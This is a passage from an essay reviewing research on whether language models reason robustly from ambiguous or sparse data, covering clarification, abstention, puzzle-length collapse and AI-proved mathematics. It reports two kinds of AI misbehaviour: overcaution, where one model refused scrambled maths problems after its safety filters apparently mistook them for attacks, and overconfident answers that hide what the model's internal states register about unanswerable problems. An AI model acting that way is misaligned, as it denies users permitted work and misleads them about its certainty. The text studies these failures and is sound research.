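The paper's title may overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, since most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 instead labelled most ambiguous questions clear, correctly identifying at most 27% of them, compared with about 90% of the clear questions.

The newest model in that study was GPT-4.1, but *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found the same behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When models weren't warned that a request might be ambiguous, they tried to fulfill it in their first reply and often assumed the wrong meaning. This is a small fault when the user can easily correct the answer, as with "Annie", but it is more serious when the user doesn't know that the model has made an assumption.

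### Asking for the missing fact

If Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't work out how many are left without asking how many she started with. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains thousands of problems that each lack one necessary fact. The model chose a question from a list, and its choice was correct if the answer to that question would make the problem solvable. The table compares two of the best models with a simple program that searches up to ten steps back from the goal.

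| Type of problem | o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths in words | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Logic | 50% | 37% | 99.8% |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 42% | 47% | 94% |

The logic and planning problems offered about 40 questions to choose from on average, and the maths problems only three or four, which explains some of the difference. But models often failed to identify the fact they needed even when they could use it correctly. When Li and colleagues looked only at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, Gemini's score on logic stayed at 37%, and its score on planning rose only from 47% to 54%.

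Li and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and early 2025. Tests of newer models have mostly measured how often they ask questions, which is a different skill. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each did 100 simulated office tasks with information missing and could ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

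*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested more recent models on computer tasks for simulated users who left some requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%. The other models asked at most 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 53% were about something the user had already stated and 24% were about something the user had left out.

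However, asking questions did not always help in this test. The simulated users often added details that were not part of the task, and 9% of their answers contradicted it. For a given task, asking a question was associated with a better result for four models and a worse one for five. The low rates are therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than they first appear, but repeating questions the user had already answered is clearly a fault.

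### Declining to answer

If a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight, any specific dose would be a guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary fact, and others have a false premise or no known answer. A model passes if it declines to give a definite answer, points out the problem or expresses uncertainty.

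Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 405 billion weights did hardly any better than those with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in written reasoning declined to answer 24% less often on average than the models they were based on, even in maths and science. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts but still led to a definite answer, or filled in the missing fact with a made-up one. An instruction describing when not to answer improved the results of both kinds of model.

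The best-known models in AbstentionBench, GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024. A later study, *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026), tested whether models would stand by their first response in a medical conversation while a user suggested wrong answers one after another. GPT-5.2 was much better at sticking to a correct answer than at continuing to decline when it should. Its accuracy when defending a correct answer was only 2.3 percentage points lower than when it saw all the options at once, but its rate of declining to answer fell by 29.5 points. GPT-5.2 is older than the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, so current models may do better.

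### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In some tests, the model receives the missing facts later without asking for them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one problem, the model first learns that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight, then that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, and then that he wants 60. At this point, three hours is a sensible answer. The model then learns that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so a model that has already answered three hours has to change its answer.

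Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed on average 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the complete instruction at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for writing database queries fell from 97% to 44%. Rewording the instructions was not the main problem, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message.

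Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. Repeating all the pieces of the instructions at the end raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77%, short of the 93% it got with complete instructions.

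The newest models in this experiment were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the test with models that could look up documents. Most still did worse when the question came in pieces, but at least one did nearly as well as when it got the whole question at once.

### Changing beliefs as evidence comes in

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update the probability of each explanation as evidence arrives. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared language models and people with a program that applies the rule exactly. The task was to recommend one of three flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, the assistant learned which flight the user preferred. One choice usually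 fits many combinations of preferences, so a good assistant should improve as it sees more choices.

Most of the models improved little or not at all. Qiu and colleagues then trained three of them on conversations between simulated users and the Bayesian program, including the program's wrong guesses. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on conversations in which the assistant was always right. The table shows the results for one of the three, Gemma 2 9B. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

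| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma, before the extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The model learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers. This is probably because a correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the assistant has no evidence about yet, while the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far.

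The training also improved Gemma's performance on tasks that were not part of it. Its score rose from 37% to 66% for recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% for choosing real products in an online shop. The shopping result matters more, because shoppers' possible preferences are too varied and vague for anyone to easily write a Bayesian program to infer them. A network can therefore learn a method from a symbolic program and apply it where such a program would be hard to write. However, the tasks were all of one general type, in which the assistant infers a person's taste from past choices.

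Qiu and colleagues did not test reasoning models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) included newer models and measured how far 16 pieces of scientific evidence moved their confidence towards the truth. Claude Opus 5's confidence moved least. Its average shift would raise a starting confidence of 50% to about 58%, while the average shift of a Qwen3 model without written reasoning would raise it to about 73%. A smaller shift is not necessarily worse, since weak evidence should change a belief only slightly.

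### Testing a guess by trying to break it

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one followed it too. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fits both that rule and the real one, "any three increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3, for example, would have shown that their guess was too narrow. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it.

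Proposing examples that fit a guess isn't always a mistake, though people often call this habit confirmation bias. If someone guesses "any three numbers" and the rule is "increasing numbers", the example 6, 4, 2 fits the guess but not the rule, so trying it proves the guess wrong. The habit does harm when the guess is narrower than the rule.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 80 such games with 16 rules. With the basic instructions, the models solved between 6% of the games (a small Qwen3 model) and 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Gemini's result is close to the share of Wason's participants who succeeded, but they had only one rule to find and different time limits. Both people and models did better when they made more tests that contradicted their current guess.

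Jhaveri and colleagues also changed the instructions, for example by telling models to try a triple with the opposite property. For models that reasoned in writing, this and a second type of prompt raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. So models failed at least partly because they ran too few disconfirming tests. This was not the only reason, because switching on written reasoning helped Qwen3 models solve more games even though a smaller share of their tests was disconfirming. After training on conversations that used the improved instructions, models also did better at a task about cause and effect and at correcting their own mistakes in maths.

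Wason's experiment is probably in language models' training data, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with categories. A model might be given the names of a bat, a seabird and a tarsier when the rule is "animals". If it guessed "vertebrates", it could find its mistake only by testing something that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests were examples it predicted would fit its guess. For models without reasoning training, that share was 66% to 82%, and the best of them found the rule in 41% of games.

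In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had adults and models work out which objects activated a machine. Some models were nearly as accurate as the adults, but they often used more tests to get there. The task was harder for both when the machine needed two objects at once.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) measured the information in each experiment directly. Players arranged objects into scenes and learned whether each scene followed a hidden rule. The models' scenes generally had lower expected information gain than other players' scenes, and randomly generated scenes were surprisingly competitive. Adding a calculation that picked the best of ten proposed scenes did not consistently help. A similar method worked better in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026). A language model proposed questions for a shopper,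 and a separate calculation chose the one with the highest expected information gain. This made the questions more informative and the system more likely to find the product the shopper wanted. Such a calculation can only choose among the ideas it receives, so the network still has to propose at least one good experiment and the right explanations.

ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to find rules by experiment, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions there than the median successful player. Jhaveri, Bertolazzi and their colleagues published their tests before Astra came out, so the scores they reported probably understate what the best models can now do.

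### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Developers face the same problem when they choose a network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce networks that are equally accurate on test data but behave differently in use.

Suppose every photograph of a cow in a collection shows it on grass, and no other animal appears on grass. One network might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass. Both would identify every cow in test photographs from the same collection, but only the first would recognise a cow on a beach. The test scores are ambiguous evidence because either network could have produced them. Testing on more photographs of cows on grass would not distinguish the networks, but testing on a few photographs of cows on sand would.

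A developer who doesn't know which photographs to collect can train several networks from different random starting weights and look for cases where they disagree. The training data do not settle those cases. But the networks can also agree and be wrong, because networks with the same structure may share an unsuitable prior. If grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow, all of them may rely on grass to identify cows.

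### Missing ability or the wrong reward?

If a model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always worthwhile. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses w points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Training that rewards only correct answers can therefore make a model overconfident in its replies even if it can recognise its own uncertainty.

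Several results fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of one model from successive stages of training and found that it was less likely to decline to answer after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traces models' poor results on unanswerable questions to their reasoning training, and reports that a different reward improved those results.

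Models may do badly with instructions that arrive in pieces for a similar reason. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack the ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide the best evidence of this ability in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small models to respond to instructions given in pieces as the same models did to complete ones. This restored 92–100% of the original performance without a stronger model as a teacher.

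Current models also ask more often when a question is appropriate. On PersonaCUABench tasks that involved taking an action, models asked a question 78% of the time when the user wanted to review the action first, and 16% when the user told them to go ahead. But most of these questions were only requests for confirmation, which require much less skill than working out what information is missing.

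A poor reward is a less convincing explanation when the task itself is to choose a question or an experiment. QuestBench gave models credit for picking the right question, yet they often failed to pick it on logic problems they could solve once they had the missing fact. In ZendoWorld, the model gained no obvious advantage from choosing an uninformative scene. These results suggest that at least the models tested lack skill at finding out what is missing.

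Premise 2 requires networks to recognise when the evidence does not settle an answer, and many still fall short of this in ordinary use. But these failures give less support to premise 3, that further training cannot overcome the weakness. Training improved how models updated their beliefs, handled instructions given in pieces and tested their guesses, and some of the gains carried over to other tasks. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they do not show how well one model could learn all these skills together.

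## Tests with altered and longer reasoning problems

Researchers test language models by changing a reasoning problem in ways that shouldn't matter, or lengthening it while keeping its rule, and seeing whether accuracy holds. Similarly, a pupil who can work out how many apples are in three bags of four should do just as well with pears or with five bags of six, but one who has only memorised "twelve" will not. The test problems state everything the solver needs, so they mainly test the claim about robustness in premise 2, that neural networks alone cannot reason robustly from sparse, ambiguous data.

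*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and rewrites them in several ways, for example by rephrasing them, renaming things or adding distractions. It calls the model's success robust if no type of rewrite lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and spurious if any type lowers it by 25 or more.

### New numbers and small kiwis

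In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways. They also made versions with two extra conditions, which require more steps, and versions with an extra clause that should not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

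| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems usually lowered scores a little, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. One explanation is that some of the original problems were in the models' training data. But a score on 100 problems can easily be off by several points by chance. Critics argued that a statistical test should allow for this, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

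The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Giving models eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra clause did not generally fix such mistakes.

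Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi mistake fits that explanation well, but some of the other added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated ones. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so assuming that every fact matters usually works. The newer model, o1-preview, was also less affected by the added clauses, losing 15 points compared with GPT-4o's 32.

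### Puzzles that grow

Small networks trained from scratch had failed on SCAN commands that required more actions than their training examples. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked for a similar weakness in large reasoning models. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as well. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
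- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude was almost perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero with more. Accuracy on the other puzzles also collapsed beyond a certain size. As the models approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt contained a complete method for solving the Tower of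 Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Replies to the Apple study

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles the models had failed were impossible, because a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across the river. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version, but replied that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

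Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with solvable cases. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the size given to the earlier models for three pairs. It also reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although those solutions are much shorter. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so a long solution only repeats a simple pattern.

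Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. This can explain failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but not the collapse at eight disks. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so the 64,000 tokens allowed would be enough for 12 disks but not for 13. In another replication, a model cut its list of moves short "to avoid making this too long". But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled at around eight disks.

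A third objection was that the test required models to list every move. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Most of the answers were correct, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. This reply is fair, but it also weakens their own case, because a model that knows the method but loses track of the steps while applying it has a different fault from one that cannot find a method.

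### Reasoning and execution

Small error rates add up over the moves of a long solution, as they do over the cells of a large ARC grid. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will produce a perfect solution only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). At 99% per move, its chance is about 1 in 30,000.

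This simple formula does not fit the Apple results. It predicts that a model that typically makes its first mistake around move 40 should often fail within 31 moves too, but Claude almost never did. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fitted their data poorly. They suggest that a network's attention mechanism, which determines how much the network uses each earlier token, is always slightly off, and that these small errors add up as the task gets longer. In their account, the network produces a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold.

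Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When the second number is 2, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, using invented values that make the two agree at 100 moves.

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
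|---|---|---|
| 31 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 255 | 31% | 14% |
| 1,023 | 0.9% | 1% |

Accumulating errors produce the pattern that Shojaee and colleagues saw, in which scores were nearly perfect on short puzzles and then fell steeply on longer ones. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not help, and told the models exactly how to choose each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the puzzles got longer, and the formula fitted the decline well.

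A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so this is not proof. The formula also failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was switching methods depending on how long the numbers were. That sounds more like the inconsistent reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues describe.

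Still, when a model fails after receiving the full method, it has failed to execute that method. The short River Crossing puzzles are better evidence of a failure to reason, because errors have little chance to build up over 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, which would support the critics' view that networks depend on familiar problems. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a network from the same period, solved many of these puzzles.

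### A million moves without a mistake

If execution is the problem, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training:

1. Each call to the model asked for one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
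2. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong.
3. It kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other.
4. It passed the resulting position to the next call.

The system made all the moves correctly. If each answer is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is

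(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that only one wrong answer is possible. With p = 99.9% and 20 disks, a lead of one vote gives almost no chance of success, a lead of two gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance.

In Meyerson and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 mini got much further with the puzzle than Gemini 2.5 Pro had when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split it into stages, so the way a task is organised can matter more than the model. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They tested how well the model carried out a plan, and not whether it could divide up an unfamiliar problem by itself.

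### Newer models

The best models of 2026 handle many alterations well. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing words, mixing two problems together or writing the text in a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for some smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack.

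Even Gemini, one of the strong models, scored only 65% on one set of problems when the text snaked up and down a grid in columns, compared with 99% when it snaked across in rows. The open models' low scores may be partly due to a 32,000-token limit, because running out of tokens counted as a failure. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), which used a different kind of test, reports that Gemini 3 Pro maintained its high performance when the planning problems were disguised.

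Models that cannot run code still struggle with longer problems. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models a task that can be pictured as a machine with switches and 12 lamps. Each hidden rule has its own switch and three lamps, and is active when the switch is on and all three lamps are lit. The machine outputs 1 if an odd number of rules are active, and 0 otherwise. The model is given the earlier rules and 32 examples in which the next rule's switch is on. It must work out which of the 220 possible sets of three lamps belongs to that rule.

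To do this, it has to count the active known rules in each example, work out whether the new rule must be active too, and find the three lamps that fit all the results. The examples always contain enough information, but the calculation grows with the number of earlier rules. The table shows how often two models from mid-2026 found the rule.

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
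|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code were server errors. Without code, performance does collapse on a task that requires inferring a rule from a few examples. Koplow and colleagues describe this as a failure to reason beyond the training data. But the models could nearly always write a program that found the rule, so they had a method for inferring it. With 127 known rules, applying that method without code means checking about 2,000 cases in which a switch is on. In another test, small models that had just solved one step with a program scored close to chance on the next when they could no longer run it, even though the program was still in their context. This suggests that the main difficulty is execution.

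### Why a collapse need not be a limit

Any solver, human or machine, that sometimes makes mistakes and cannot correct them will fail if the task is long enough. Researchers who keep lengthening a puzzle can therefore expect every generation of models to collapse at some point. The length at which they collapse is more informative than the collapse itself, especially if people attempt the same task under the same conditions.

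The length of problem a model can solve can change quickly with small changes in its accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. On a task of 500 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 61%. A near-zero score may therefore mean either that a model is far from solving a task or that its error rate is slightly too high.

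If a model stays accurate on newly reworded versions of test problems, it cannot simply have memorised the original answers. A drop in accuracy could come from memorisation, but also from an ambiguous clause, a refusal or a token limit.

Premise 3 is that more data, larger networks or further training cannot overcome the weakness. To support it, researchers would have to show that the threshold has stopped moving from one generation of models to the next, or explain why the error rate cannot fall further. Shojaee and colleagues tested models from a single period, so their results could not show such a trend. Raju and Netrapalli trace the errors to a part of the network's structure, but the amount of noise differs between models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle longer tasks than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

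## Evidence from systems in use

Models' failures on increasingly long puzzles do not show how well they perform outside such tests. AI systems in use have done very well in some fields and poorly in others. Much of the difference comes from how much data a field has and how easily people can check an answer.

| Field | Data to learn from | Checking an answer | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
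| Mathematics | A vast literature and endless practice problems | A program can check a complete proof exactly | Proofs of famous open problems |
| Software | Vast amounts of public code | Tests often run in seconds | Tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
| Driving | Recordings from large fleets of cars | Serious mistakes are rare and dangerous | Driverless taxis in some cities |
| General-purpose robots | Millions of hours of demonstrations | Each attempt takes time and equipment | Trouble with complex, open-ended tasks |
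| One employer's way of working | A few examples and comments | A manager's opinion, sometimes weeks later | Little lasting improvement from experience |

When answers can be checked quickly, repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect checker, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of producing and identifying at least one correct proof. Without a checker, the model's answer would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

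### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function not already accounted for lie on one line. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. In the attempt, Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%.

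In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), this result limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly the square root of x. For x = 10¹⁶, the two limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

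On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the full proof, which he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

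OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof, which the company formalized in Lean a day after finding it. The result settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

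djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during this wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem, so AI companies could not choose the list to suit their models.

### What the proofs say about reasoning

Nobody had written down solutions to these problems, so the models cannot have memorised them. Some of the results also used known ideas in unexpected places. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his, which brings an object from one branch of mathematics into another, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Lake and Baroni's early networks could not use "jump" in a new combination, but the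 newer models can combine techniques from different branches of mathematics. This is strong evidence against the view that networks fail at every problem unlike their training examples.

It is less clear how many new ideas the proofs contain. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the weaker Riemann result describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Human experts have unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof of the full hypothesis is much harder to judge. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people understanding. Their objection concerns the proof's value to mathematicians,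 not whether a network could find a valid argument that nobody had found before.

The results are much weaker evidence about learning from sparse data. The definitions and rules in a mathematical problem are complete, and the answer follows from them even when nobody knows it yet. A doctor or a detective, by contrast, may have evidence that fits two answers equally well. Choosing a promising approach to a mathematical problem does take judgement from incomplete evidence, but a wrong choice wastes only computing time.

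The field is also rich in data. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counted 16,576 references in OpenAI's papers to work by 9,399 human authors. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

### How often the models failed

A list of solved problems doesn't show how many others a model tried, but a few projects report both the number tried and the number solved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs over many rounds. Glitchwire reports on AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system that combines language models with Lean.

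| System | Problems tried | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 problems in several areas | 23 small improvements on the best known answer | 34% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős | 9 solved | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 492 conjectures about number sequences | 44 proved | 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 major open problems | 372 full or partial results | 9% |

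AlphaEvolve also matched the best known answer on 36 problems and fell short on the remaining eight. OpenAI's 372 results include full solutions to 63% of the problems they cover and special cases of another 27%. The models fully solved about 6% of all the problems they tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

A 6% success rate on problems that no mathematician had solved is still remarkable. Each result was also fairly cheap, taking about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. But in a field without a proof checker, someone would have to pick out the few good answers from the many bad ones. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received for the rest.

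### Where the seeds came from

A mystery in cryptography was a more direct test of inference from a few clues. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages. The curves came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which supplied a 20-byte "seed" for each one. A public procedure scrambles the seed, and the result determines part of the curve's formula. Nobody outside the agency knew where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that the NSA had tried a huge number of them until it found a curve with a secret weakness.

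The best available story pointed in the wrong direction. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, Jerry Solinas of the NSA was supposed to have made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this theory, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The model found the answer in under half an hour:

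1. It noticed a telltale pattern in the leading bits of the seeds, as Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) explains. The pattern pointed to a common random number generator from the drand48 family.
2. This generator stores a number X of 48 binary digits. At each step it replaces X with the remainder of 25,214,903,917 × X + 11 after division by 2⁴⁸. Each byte of output reveals only the first eight digits of X.
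3. Since every step is a multiplication and an addition, the hidden digits at successive steps have to satisfy a set of linear equations. Claude recovered them with lattice reduction, a method for finding small whole numbers that satisfy such equations.
4. The generator had started from the computer's clock, which counts the seconds since the beginning of 1970.

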